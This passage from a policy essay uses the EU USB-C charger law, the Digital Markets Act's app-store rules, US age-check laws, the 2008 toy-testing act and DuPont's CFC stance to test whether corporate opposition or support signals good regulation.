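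*European Commission forecasts for 2024 to 2030, compared with no law, for phones, tablets, cameras and headphones.*

The reduction in waste comes from selling devices without chargers, and the common port makes that reduction slightly smaller. Apple was right that the port would add some waste, though the Commission attributed this to USB-C cables being about a fifth heavier than Lightning ones. The Commission couldn't estimate the waste from abandoned Lightning accessories, because people keep them at home for a long time before throwing them away.

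The savings for consumers, however, depend on the port. Without a common port, consumers would have spent €35 million a year more than with no law, because many would have bought a charger separately at the full retail price. So the package that manufacturers were willing to accept would have saved consumers no money.

In June 2021 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks its impact assessments, said the common port would have limited benefits for consumers and negative economic and environmental effects. It also criticized the draft assessment for using consumers' preferences to justify the port but ignoring their preferences on chargers, which 82% of people in one survey wanted in the box.

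None of these figures measures the monetary value of convenience. In a Commission survey, 63% of people said incompatible chargers had never made it hard to charge their phone, 34% said this had happened once or twice or on a few occasions, and about 4% said it had happened more often. Basalisco and colleagues found that only 0.4% of consumers regularly had serious trouble of this kind. The two surveys are consistent, because many people can have a problem occasionally even if few have it often.

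So far these are all forecasts. The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), published in June, examines which other devices the law should cover and does not measure the law's effects. It proposes adding drones, virtual-reality headsets, game controllers and wearables such as smartwatches. For wearables, it again forecasts that consumers will spend less but that waste will increase, because manufacturers already sell most of them without a charger. It also cites a survey in which 84% of Europeans viewed the law positively, but people may like a common port without knowing whether they spend less on cables. The directive requires the Commission to report on the effects of charger-free sales by 28 December 2026.

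### Would the iPhone have changed anyway?

Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline. It already used USB-C on iPads and MacBooks, so it evidently considered the connector fit for its products. How much credit the law deserves depends on when Apple would have switched without it.

The Commission's forecasts assume that Lightning would have stayed. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Does the iPhone Still Use Lightning?*, gave a plausible reason for Apple to keep it. Hundreds of millions of people owned Lightning cables and docks and had no interest in replacing them, and he thought USB-C was not clearly better for a phone. According to TechPowerUp, Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, described the coming change as compliance with the EU's mandate after a "little bit of disagreement". His description suggests that the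 law set the timing, but not how long Apple would otherwise have waited.

Comparing Europe with other countries doesn't help much either, because Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards asked for views on a similar rule in *Common charger for electrical devices* (2024), a year after iPhones with USB-C went on sale in the UK.

### Innovation that nobody sees

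Apple's warning about a frozen standard is not literally correct, because the Commission can replace USB-C with a newer connector through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that needs no new directive. It must first consult experts from the member states and consider how far the market accepts the new connector, how convenient it is, and how much waste it would prevent. The act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within two months. Either can extend that period by two months. In the meantime, the maximum charging power of USB-C has risen from 100 to 240 watts, with no change to the shape of the port.

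Inventing a different plug has still become less attractive. In 2012 Apple could put Lightning on sale and let customers decide whether they liked it. Now a company would have to show the Commission that the market accepts a new connector, even though no new phone in the EU may use it as its only charging port. The company could add the new port beside a USB-C one. It could also persuade the industry's standards body to adopt the connector, but then rivals could use it too and the company would earn less from it. If the 2009 agreement had been a binding law without the exception for adaptors, Apple could not have sold an iPhone in Europe with Lightning as its only port.

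Such a cost would be very hard to observe, because nobody can count the connectors that engineers decided not to develop. The absence of a new connector since 2024 is weak evidence that the law does no harm. The iPhone's connector has changed only twice since 2007, so two years without a new one would be unsurprising even without the law.

A possible example is an iPhone with no port. Wang (2026), in *Will iPhones Ever Get Rid Of USB-C Charging Ports?*, recounts reports from 2025 that Apple had held back plans for such a phone because it might break the EU's rules. A Commission spokesperson replied that the rules did not prevent its sale. The directive's text supports this, since the port requirement covers only devices that can charge by cable. Wang suspects Apple may still be waiting, because a panel is considering a European standard for wireless charging and will report in September 2027.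 But these are rumours about a product Apple has never announced, and Apple could have delayed it for other reasons.

The Commission's forecasts and Apple's study allow a rough estimate of how likely a delay would have to be to outweigh the law's benefits. The Commission forecast that adding the common port to the other measures would leave consumers and sellers together €113 million a year better off. If Apple would have switched two years later anyway, the port rule gained about €226 million, which a 15% chance of the €1.5 billion loss in Apple's study would cancel out. If Apple would have kept Lightning through 2030, the gain over seven years is €791 million, and the chance of a delay would have to be about 53%.

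These sums probably understate the benefits. They leave out convenience, and they count every euro of lost sales as a loss, although companies save the cost of making the cables they no longer sell. The €1.5 billion comes from a study that Apple paid for. After correcting for these problems, the law was probably better than no law, but the margin is modest and depends on a delay that nobody can measure.

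Apple's opposition was a fair sign that the rule was good. The rule took away Apple's proprietary advantage, and customers saved much of what sellers of Lightning cables lost. Anyone who had tried to charge an iPhone with a friend's cable could also see the benefit, and Apple's own laptops showed that USB-C worked. But Apple had the same reason to warn that the rule would delay innovation whether or not a delay was likely, so its warning was little help in judging that risk.

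## App-store rules on which technology companies disagree

No other large company stood to gain much from Apple's defeat over USB-C, but Apple collects its App Store commission from other companies, and some of them are large enough to campaign against it. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, and the music service Spotify have spent years asking for rules that Apple opposes.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

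The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission designated Apple as one in September 2023. Under the Act's text, published on EUR-Lex, Apple must let people install apps, and whole app stores, from elsewhere. It cannot force developers to use its payment system or stop them from charging less outside the App Store. It must also let developers tell customers about outside offers and complete those sales free of charge, which lawyers call steering.

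The Act lets Apple take measures to stop outside apps and stores from endangering the phone's hardware or operating system, as long as Apple can justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple calls the Act dangerous, and part of the dispute is about whether this security exception is wide enough.

Apple charged 15% instead of its usual 30% to small developers and on subscriptions after the first year. In March 2024 it added a second set of terms that EU developers could choose. Choi (2025), in *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?*, describes a commission of 17%, plus 3% for developers who kept Apple's payment system. Developers also owed a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, beyond the first million such installations. The fee applied even if people got the app from a rival store.

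In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for all EU developers, which took effect on 1 October.

| How the developer sells | Before March 2024 | Optional terms from March 2024 | Everyone from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, with Apple's payment system | 30% | 20% plus install fee | 26% |
| App Store, with another payment system | Generally not allowed | 17% plus install fee | 20% |
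| Rival store or developer's own website | Not allowed | Install fee only | 5% |

*Standard rates, as a share of digital sales in the EU. Small developers pay less for sales through the App Store.*

Apple also charges 15% when an app sends the customer to a website to pay. Under the new terms, a developer who had stayed on the old terms pays 26% instead of 30%. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* points out that a developer who had switched to the optional terms and uses Apple's payment system now pays more.

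The end of the install fee also helps some developers and hurts others. An app with three million first installations a year through a rival store used to owe €1 million, even if it earned nothing. If it sells €200,000 of digital goods, it now owes €10,000. But an app with half a million users and €10 million in sales used to owe nothing outside the App Store, and now owes €500,000. The change favours apps that earn less than €10 for each installation above the first million. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival store Aptoide, said removing the fee could make competition fairer between developers with different business models, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

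### What Epic and Spotify stand to gain

If the iPhone were open, Epic would pay Apple less on sales in its own games and could collect commissions from other developers. *Apple unloads a charm offensive to beat back proposed E.U. tech regulation* (Hackett and Harty, 2021) notes that Epic ultimately wants to run its own store on Apple's devices. Epic's store on personal computers charges developers a standard 12%, so a developer who moved from Apple to Epic would probably save money, but Epic would also profit.

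Spotify has a different complaint, which is that Apple sells a competing service, Apple Music, that doesn't have to pay a commission to another company. Spotify complained to the Commission in 2019, before the Act existed, and in 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under ordinary competition law. Crofts (2026), in *Apple gets new Dec. 9-10 hearing in EU court appeal*, reports that an EU court will hear Apple's challenge to the fine in December 2026.

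The rule of thumb gives conflicting answers here. Apple's opposition suggests that the Act's app-store duties are good, while Epic's and Spotify's support suggests that they are bad. Combining the signals doesn't resolve the conflict. In the first of the two hypothetical countries described earlier, a company's opposition has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and its support a ratio of 0.25. An observer who started at 60% and treated Apple's and Epic's positions as independent evidence would multiply the two ratios and end up at 36%. Counting Spotify as well would lower the estimate to 12%, and it would keep falling with every developer who joined the campaign, even though each would only be repeating that it pays Apple and would like to pay less. The same problem arises with bills that divide AI developers, as in Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026.

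Under Apple's old terms, Apple kept €3 of a €10 in-app purchase and the developer received €7. A rule that reduces Apple's share moves money from Apple to developers, which explains both sides' positions without showing whether anyone else benefits. The public benefit depends on whether developers cut their prices or make better apps, and on whether rival stores make iPhones less safe.

### From the fine to the August 2026 terms

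In June 2024 Apple became the first company that the Commission accused of breaking the Act. The accusation concerned steering. Apple let developers send customers to outside offers only through a link to a web page, and in August it announced changes in response, according to Fortune (2024). The changes did not satisfy the Commission, which fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 and ordered it to remove the restrictions, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). The Commission fined Meta €200 million on the same day for a separate breach.

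Apple revised its terms again that June. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Updates EU App Store to Comply with Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that apps could now link to a developer's website, another store or another app. The change came with new fees, which Wolters Kluwer lists as 2% for acquiring the customer and 5% to 13% for store services. Apple appealed against the fine in July, saying the decision went "far beyond what the law requires", according to MacRumors' *Apple Challenges 'Unprecedented' €500M EU Fine Over App Store Steering Rules* (2025).

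Apple also challenged its designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. It lost in July 2026, when the EU's General Court kept both the App Store and the iPhone's operating system under the Act (SCL, *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*, 2026). Apple could still appeal on points of law.

Six weeks later Apple announced its new terms and said they resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and rival distribution. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the terms and promised to monitor how Apple applied them. Lovejoy (2026) judged in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* that the fight appeared to be over. KNTS reported in *EU welcomes Apple’s new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees* that Epic disagreed and said the fees still broke the law, and that the case had not formally closed.

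Epic has an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim is easy to check against the Act. The Act says developers may promote outside offers and conclude contracts "free of charge", and Apple charges 15%. The Commission has accepted that Apple may charge something for first bringing a customer to a developer, so the correct fee isn't necessarily zero. But it has not explained in a formal decision why 15% is acceptable. Wolters Kluwer objects that, without such a decision, developers who pay the fee cannot challenge the Commission's reasoning in court. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, liked the simpler terms and slightly lower fees but thought the EU "got tricked or surrendered".

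Anyone who judged the Act by Apple's attitude towards it would have had to revise their opinion on 18 August, even though the Act's text had not changed. Apple had become comfortable with how the Commission was applying it. That was probably bad news for developers, since Apple had found terms it preferred to further litigation.

### Whether lower commissions reached users

The best data on prices come from a study that Apple paid for. Jane Choi, an economist at the consultancy Analysis Group, examined developers who joined the optional EU terms between March and September 2024. She compared their prices in the three months before and after they joined. The data covered more than 41 million transactions, about 21,000 products and €403 million in sales, all through the App Store.

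The commission typically fell by 10 percentage points, which saved these developers an estimated €20.1 million. They kept 86% of prices the same, raised 5% and lowered 9%. Among the prices that fell, the median cut was 2.5%. Some of these cuts would have happened anyway. Choi checked this with a placebo test on developers who joined in September 2024. They lowered 7% of their prices after joining, but they had also lowered 4% around September 2023, when there were no new terms to join.

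Three months may be too short for prices to fall, so Choi also followed the earliest two groups for eight months. After eight months, 90% of prices had not fallen, compared with 92% after three months. The pattern was similar for popular products, with 94% of prices staying the same or rising when weighted by transactions.

The study is fairly convincing evidence that existing apps did not quickly become cheaper in the App Store. It is weaker evidence about the Act as a whole, because the Act's supporters expect competition between stores to lower prices, and Choi did not look at prices in rival stores or on developers' websites, where developers might offer discounts. Developers also chose whether to join, and they had some reason not to cut prices while the Commission was still investigating the terms, since they might soon need to reverse the cuts. The data end in December 2024, before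 the fine and the changes that followed.

When Apple released the study, it also made claims about things the study had not measured. It said that the Act had brought "less security, less privacy, and a worse experience", according to MacRumors' *EU's Digital Markets Act Failed to Lower App Store Prices* (2025).

Choi also stresses that more than 86% of the savings went to developers outside the EU. The remaining 14% or so stayed in Europe instead of going to Apple, which is also outside the EU, though European politicians may be disappointed by the small share. The savings were considerable for developers. A commentary quoted in Tsai's *Apple-Funded Study on EU Alternative App Store Business Terms* calls €20 million in savings noteworthy against €403 million in sales. Since the sales figure includes the months before the change, the saving was closer to 10% of what the developers sold afterwards.

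A British court reached a different conclusion about prices. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled on a claim brought by the academic Rachael Kent for iPhone and iPad users. It found that Apple had overcharged developers and that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to users. For payments inside apps, it defined the overcharge as any commission above 10%. On a €10 purchase with a 30% commission, the overcharge would be €2, and the user would bear €1 of it. The total came to about £1.5 billion over ten years, according to *UK Competition Appeal Tribunal has unanimously ruled in favour of Dr Kent* (2025), a statement from Kent's law firm, Hausfeld. The tribunal's *Reasoned Order* (2025) records that Apple applied for permission to appeal.

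The tribunal and Choi could both be right. The tribunal had to estimate what people would have paid if commissions had been lower for a decade, so its estimate had to cover the prices developers chose when they launched their apps. Choi observed how developers adjusted existing prices in the months after a commission cut. A developer may take the commission into account when first setting a price but rarely change that price later.

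If developers do keep the money, the lower commission is mostly a transfer from app stores to developers. It could still do some good over time by encouraging developers to make apps that would have been unprofitable at a 30% commission, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Rival stores and withheld features

Rival app stores now exist on European iPhones, and the European Commission (2026) counted this among the Act's achievements in its first review, published in April. A new store affects prices only if enough people use it or Apple fears they will. Trusted Future, an advocacy group critical of the Act, complained that the review provided no evidence that consumers wanted or used the new options, and said the Commission was grading its own work. The European consumer organisation BEUC is friendlier to the Act and says people already have more choice, but its examples are browsers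 and messaging. It also says big technology companies too often get around the rules.

Low use of rival stores would be weak evidence either way, because it could mean that people are happy with the App Store or that Apple's install fee and other conditions kept good alternatives from starting. Apple has now dropped the install fee and made more companies eligible to run a store, so usage figures from 2027 onwards should be more informative.

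Apple has also argued that the Act makes iPhones worse by delaying new features. Slashdot's *Apple Warns UK Against Introducing Tougher Tech Regulation* (2025) reports that Apple warned Britain that similar rules would have the same result there. Apple also complained that it had received over 100 requests for access under the EU rules, some from big rivals that wanted sensitive user data. Europeans did have to wait several months longer than Americans for Apple's AI features on the iPhone, and Apple withheld a feature that shows the phone's screen on a Mac.

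These delays have little to do with app stores, though. Apple attributes them mainly to another duty in the Act, which requires it to give other companies' devices and services the same access to the iPhone's functions as its own. A person could think that duty too burdensome and still favour rival app stores. The delays hurt users whatever the reason, but because Apple decides which features to hold back, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the delay the law required.

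One reader commenting under the Slashdot article almost defined the rule of thumb, writing that if a large technology company warns that something will stifle innovation, it must be a very good thing. Another reader had already pointed out that Apple also opposed government demands for a way into locked phones. This case is awkward for the rule because few of Apple's critics think those demands were good for users. A third reader replied that Apple sells privacy as part of its brand and would have lost customers by giving in. That explanation is plausible, but it explains Apple's opposition to both policies by their private effect on Apple, which doesn't imply that both policies were good.

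### Whether open iPhones are less safe

In November 2021, while the EU was still drafting the Act, Apple sent its software chief, Craig Federighi, to a conference in Lisbon to argue against sideloading, or installing apps from outside the official store. He called it an "unlocked side door" for criminals. Hackett and Harty thought Apple had a point, since the company has a good reputation for security, but they also thought it had a "blatant self-interest" in keeping control of apps.

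The strongest evidence for Apple's fear comes from Iran. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026) examined three large unauthorised iPhone app stores there over five and a half months, covering more than 1,767 apps, and found that the stores exposed people to pirated and tampered software and took revenue from developers. The stores grew up because sanctions and censorship had cut Iranians off from ordinary apps, and they are not supervised by anyone with authority over the iPhone.

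In Europe, Apple still puts every app through Notarization, a basic review for serious threats, wherever people download it. Apple defends this partly by saying that a criminal distributing an app from a website could otherwise harm people for a long time before anyone noticed. Because of this review, Europe's experience can't show what would happen if Apple had no control over outside apps. It can show whether rival stores are safe with Notarization, but the European Commission's review of the Digital Markets Act did not assess the law's effects on security, according to Trusted Future. A Commission spokesperson had earlier said that the Act does not require companies to lower their privacy or security standards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but people could still lose money to scams in a badly run store.

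*"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) explains that Mac developers can distribute notarized software from their own websites and pay Apple only $99 a year for membership of its developer programme. So Apple can check software for threats without taking a share of the sales. Federighi told an American court in 2021 that Macs had more malware than Apple found acceptable. That is a reason to keep some review on phones, but not to charge a commission of 20% or 26%.

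The British tribunal made a similar distinction when it rejected Apple's defence. It said the restrictions "cannot sensibly be justified as being necessary or proportionate" to the benefits Apple claimed. Apple's warnings about unreviewed software deserve to be taken seriously, but most of the money in the dispute depends on fees that don't affect security.

The rule that lets developers use other payment systems and rival stores is probably better than the old 30% arrangement, provided that Notarization continues. Users will probably gain less than Epic and Spotify suggest, and better evidence on rival stores could change this judgement. In the United States, senators from both parties reintroduced a similar bill, the Open App Markets Act, in June 2025. It would apply to app stores with more than 50 million American users, and its supporters and opponents are much the same as in Europe.

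### Age checks and Meta's change of position

Meta is a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act and has fought the fine the European Commission gave it. In the United States, however, it has asked legislators to put new duties on app stores. The bills try to protect children online by requiring checks of phone users' ages, and the companies disagree mostly about who should have to do the checking.

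Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later. Both require the app store to verify each user's age group, link a child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or buys something in it. The store then tells the app's developer the user's age group. Meta, Snap and X welcomed Utah's bill and said parents wanted a single place to give permission. Google accused Meta of trying to offload its responsibility for children's safety. Apple objected that a person would have to hand over sensitive information just to download a weather app, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the governor of Texas to ask for changes or a veto.

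Other states require social networks to check ages themselves. Technology trade groups that include Meta have challenged several of those laws in court. Under Utah's app-store law, Apple and Google pay for the checks and handle the documents, while Meta receives the result. Developers who rely on that result in good faith get some protection from liability if it is wrong.

Meta's support and Apple's opposition would probably both reverse if a legislature moved the duty to check ages from app stores to social networks, though the benefit to children might hardly change. That benefit depends on factors such as how accurate the checks are and how easily a teenager can avoid them, which can't be inferred from the companies' positions. Checking age once per phone could be less intrusive than having twenty apps ask for identification, but it covers every adult who wants any app and does nothing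 when a child opens a social network in a browser.

In December 2025, shortly before the Texas law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it because it probably violated free speech. He compared the law's broad reach to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. Texas appealed the ruling.

California chose a lighter version in October 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. Whoever sets up a child's phone or computer will enter the child's age, the operating system will pass an age group to apps, and nobody will have to show identification. Google and Meta both supported it. Their support is easy to understand, because neither has to run a costly verification system, but it doesn't show that the law will do much, since a parent or child can type in the wrong age.

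## Toy makers and the 2008 American safety-testing law

California's age-check law required little of Google and Meta, but in 2007 America's big toy makers asked for compulsory safety testing of their own products, which would cost them money. The rule of thumb that companies' support makes a rule suspect would count that request against the law Congress then passed. Many small toy makers did come to think the law was bad, because the testing threatened to put them out of business.

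### The recalls of 2007

The United States has banned lead paint on toys since 1978 because lead can permanently damage a child's brain. Toys with lead paint still reached shops in 2007. Companies recalled more than 17 million toys for excess lead, according to the House Small Business Committee (2009). Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price accounted for six recalls and more than 2 million toys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*.

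So a good rule already existed, and companies were breaking it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces it, had 401 employees, down from 900 in 1977. Sally Greenberg of Consumers Union gave these figures at a Senate hearing in September 2007, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Enhancing the Safety of Our Toys* (2008). She also cited a CPSC study estimating that manufacturers cannot account for 70% to 90% of infant products after a recall. Catching a dangerous toy before it goes on sale therefore does much more good than recalling it later.

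Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, told the same hearing that the paint had got through because some suppliers had not given their subcontractors certified paint and one had skipped a required paint test. Mattel now required tests on every batch of paint and on samples from every production run, in its own laboratories or ones it had certified. Eckert also supported proposals for independent organisations to accredit toy-testing laboratories. He did not ask for the laboratories themselves to be independent, a difference that became important two years later.

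The Toy Industry Association made the clearest statements on behalf of the whole industry. Its 500 members supplied more than 85% of the toys sold in the country. At the September hearing its president, Carter Keithley, asked the government to make inspection compulsory for all toys. Only two of the eleven companies that had recalled toys over lead paint so far that year were manufacturing members of the association. But the scandal hurt the other members too, since 65% of Americans told Gallup that they were trying to avoid Chinese products, and most toys came from China. A testing law would bind companies outside the association and might win back parents' trust. It might also burden smaller competitors more than the association's big members. Keithley would have given the same testimony whether the association wanted to restore trust or to burden its competitors.

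Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* records. The Act limited lead in every material in a children's product, not only the paint, and the limit later fell to 100 parts per million. It also required an accredited third-party laboratory to test products for children aged 12 and under before sale.

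Keithley (2008), in *Federal Law a Tribute to Participatory Government*, welcomed both the lead limit and the testing. But according to WISPIRG, a Wisconsin consumer group, manufacturers had also requested amendments that would have weakened the Act, and the Senate defeated them. Claybrook (2007), in *House Committee Should Put Children First, Pass Tougher Toy Regulations*, complained that a House committee had given in to industry lobbyists and made the testing requirement far too narrow. A reader of Keithley's statement alone would have overestimated how much of the law toy makers had asked for.

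### Mattel's own laboratories

The Act made an exception for a manufacturer's own laboratory, which counts as a third party if the CPSC finds that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must also have a "firewall", meaning procedures that protect its results from company pressure, alert the CPSC to any such pressure, and let employees report it confidentially. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Mattel, Inc* records that Mattel lobbied on the House bill that became the Act. Once the Act was in force, Mattel asked the CPSC for permission to use its own laboratories, according to Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009).

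In July 2009 the CPSC's staff recommended the first seven of these laboratories, all owned by Mattel, to the commissioners in *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009). The laboratories were in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California. All seven would test for lead paint, and four would also test for small parts that a child could choke on. A committee of four senior officials had judged the laboratories from documents such as training records, laboratory manuals and organisation charts. The commissioners approved the laboratories soon after Mattel agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the lead-paint ban.

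Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health told the Los Angeles Times that Mattel was gaining a competitive advantage, because smaller companies would have to pay outside laboratories. Mattel replied that its testers worked "feet away from our production lines" and could do more testing than any other toy company. Both were probably right. Mattel had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, according to California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*, so the exception for in-house laboratories let it meet the new testing requirement partly with equipment and staff it already had. In 2010 the CPSC approved two more Mattel laboratories and two from other companies, but a toy maker working from home could hardly use the exception.

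It is harder to say whether the exception made toys less safe. The Los Angeles Times noted in August 2009 that Mattel had had no lead recalls since 2007. That good record came before Mattel's laboratories had done much testing under the new arrangement.

### The same fee for a hundred toys or a million

The burden on small companies came mainly from the way testing costs work. CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011) estimated the cost for an imaginary toy with one metal part, two plastic parts and four colours of paint. Testing one sample for everything would cost $1,114: only $114 for lead, $500 for other heavy metals in the paint, $450 for phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), and $50 to check whether the toy breaks dangerously. The CPSC thought one sample would seldom be enough, and testing four would cost $4,456.

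The laboratory charges this amount for each design, however many copies the company sells. A company that makes 100 copies pays $44.56 per toy, and one that makes 1,000,000 pays less than half a cent. If each toy earns its maker $4, as the CPSC assumed, the small company spends 11 times its revenue on testing and the large one spends about 0.1% of its revenue.

The CPSC also worked out the yearly cost for three imaginary companies, including record-keeping and the toys used up in testing.

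| Company | Designs | Copies of each | Revenue | Testing cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 100,000 | $400 million | 1.2% |
| Smaller | 100 | 10,000 | $4 million | About 12% |
| Very small, under the 2008 rules | 10 | 1,000 | $40,000 | Over 100% |
| Very small, with the relief Congress gave in 2011 | 10 | 1,000 | $40,000 | 15.6% |

Profits are typically about 5% of revenue, so the large company's 1.2% cost would take almost a quarter of its profit if it could not raise prices. But it can reduce the cost in ways that small companies cannot. Laboratories give discounts to big customers, whereas the Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small toy makers and shops, complained about minimum fees for each item. A company with its own accredited laboratory could also go three years between outside tests instead of one.

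### What small makers said

William John Woods had been making wooden toys in Maine for 35 years and finished them with walnut oil and beeswax. He told The World that testing would cost $300 to $400 per product, and that each size and colour counted as a separate product. He put the total at $30,000 a year, or about $15 for each of the roughly 2,000 toys he sold annually.

In *Handmade Toy Alliance Testimony*, Chuckas (2010) gave a Senate subcommittee other examples. John Greco of New Jersey made a $110 wooden aeroplane. He left the wood unfinished, so it needed no lead test, but one round of safety testing would destroy 12 planes. He would lose $1,320 in sales, in addition to the laboratory's fee, and he stopped making children's products. A Texas company that sewed toy monsters designed by children decided to close because it could not afford to test every monster.

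The Handmade Toy Alliance, which criticised the law, represented small businesses, while Mattel's own trade association had praised it. Yet some of the law's defenders seem to have assumed that opposition came from big companies, which would have counted in the law's favour by the rule of thumb. Nancy Cowles, who ran the child-safety group Kids In Danger, had implied that "big money interests" were leading the opposition, and a board member of the alliance answered her in Roll Call's *Small Businesses Are Being Hurt by New Toy Safety Law* (2009).

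Small makers were just as self-interested as Mattel. They would have wanted an exemption even if their toys were dangerous, so their assurances that the toys were safe deserve little weight. The CPSC even thought that hand-assembled toys might need more samples tested because they vary more. The makers' complaint about testing costs was more credible because anyone could check it against laboratories' prices. The CPSC did so and concluded that the rule would hurt small companies disproportionately because testing costs are "relatively fixed".

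### The aim and the compliance machinery

Chuckas asked Congress to exempt companies that made fewer than 10,000 units a year from third-party testing, but not from the safety standards. Her request distinguishes the law's aim of keeping dangerous toys away from children from its compliance rules, which cover the tests, certificates and records companies use to show they have met the standards. A company can sincerely support the aim and still seek the compliance rules that suit it best, as Mattel did when it asked to use its own laboratories. A company can also object to the compliance rules without wanting to sell dangerous toys.

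The CPSC had already separated the testing duty from the safety limits. It suspended the duty for certain children's products in January 2009 and extended the suspension that December, but every product still had to meet the limits, according to Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Votes To Extend Stay Of Certification and Third Party Testing Requirements* (2009).

In August 2011, Congress amended the Act through *Public Law 112-28*, which lets a company with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue register as a small-batch manufacturer. If the company makes no more than 7,500 units of a product a year, the CPSC must either offer it a cheaper way to show that the product complies or waive third-party testing. Small makers must still have an outside laboratory test their toys for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts. For the CPSC's imaginary toy, the change cuts the cost of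 one round of tests from $1,114 to $102.

Revenue thresholds, which California's AI bills also use to spare small companies, can leave companies above the threshold with high costs. In the CPSC's example, the company with $4 million in revenue gets no relief and spends about 12% of its revenue on testing. The CPSC could have helped some such companies by exempting products with low sales from repeat tests, but it put off that decision when it issued its final testing rule in November 2011.

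There is a reasonable case for the remaining testing duty. Parents cannot see lead, and CPSC staff who examined children's shoes found several products where one sample met the lead limit and another exceeded it. But CPSC commissioner Anne Northup, who voted against the testing rule, reported a staff estimate that the whole Act would cost the economy billions of dollars. The CPSC declined to do a cost-benefit analysis, so it is unclear whether the testing is worth its cost.

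Comparing the original testing duty with the amended one is easier. For the same fee, testing a design that sells a million copies can protect 10,000 times as many children as testing one that sells a hundred. The 2008 version made the makers of both designs pay for the full set of tests. Congress passed a better version in 2011, so the original duty was a bad rule by comparison, and the small makers had correctly identified its flaw.

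### The lead limits

The ban on lead paint is easy to defend, given what lead does to children and how many toys broke the ban in 2007. The new limit on lead in other materials was sensible for toys that children put in their mouths. But it counted all the lead in a material, including lead that a child was unlikely to absorb, so it also covered brass zips and the valve stems on bicycle tyres.

The Handmade Toy Alliance also objected to this. It wanted a limit based on absorbable lead and opposed the reduction from 300 to 100 parts per million, so small makers were objecting to the lead limits as well as the testing. Congress accepted part of the criticism in 2011. It exempted off-road vehicles and most used products, set a looser limit for the metal parts of bicycles, and allowed exceptions for products that needed lead and would not measurably raise the lead level in a child's blood. It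 kept the 100 parts per million limit for newly made toys. One supporter said in the Congressional Record (2011) that the amendment would not undo the law's strict protections.

Mattel's position was little help in judging the Act. The company already required its suppliers to meet the lead-paint standard, and the scandal had damaged its reputation, so it had good reason to favour strict rules on lead in toys, whether or not the limits made sense for zips and bicycles. An observer who distrusted the Act because big toy makers welcomed it would have been partly right about the testing duty, but would have rejected limits that protected children. The small makers' evidence pointed to a narrower remedy, which was to keep the limits and change who had to pay for which tests.

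## Companies that asked for environmental limits on CFCs and carbon

Toy makers asked for testing after a scandal, and the fixed costs of testing hurt their smallest competitors most. DuPont's request for a rule was more surprising because it was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. It opposed most limits on CFCs for about twelve years, then asked for a worldwide limit in 1986. Few environmental rules have worked as well as the treaty that followed, so distrusting it because DuPont wanted it would have been a serious mistake.

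### DuPont's years of opposition

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer screens out harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and damage some crops.

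DuPont had more than half of America's capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for that research. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

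In 1975, before the federal government acted, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large companies followed, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. This left American producers with more capacity than they needed, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach.

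In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organise producers and users against the proposal. The pressure to regulate soon faded, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

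### Why DuPont changed sides

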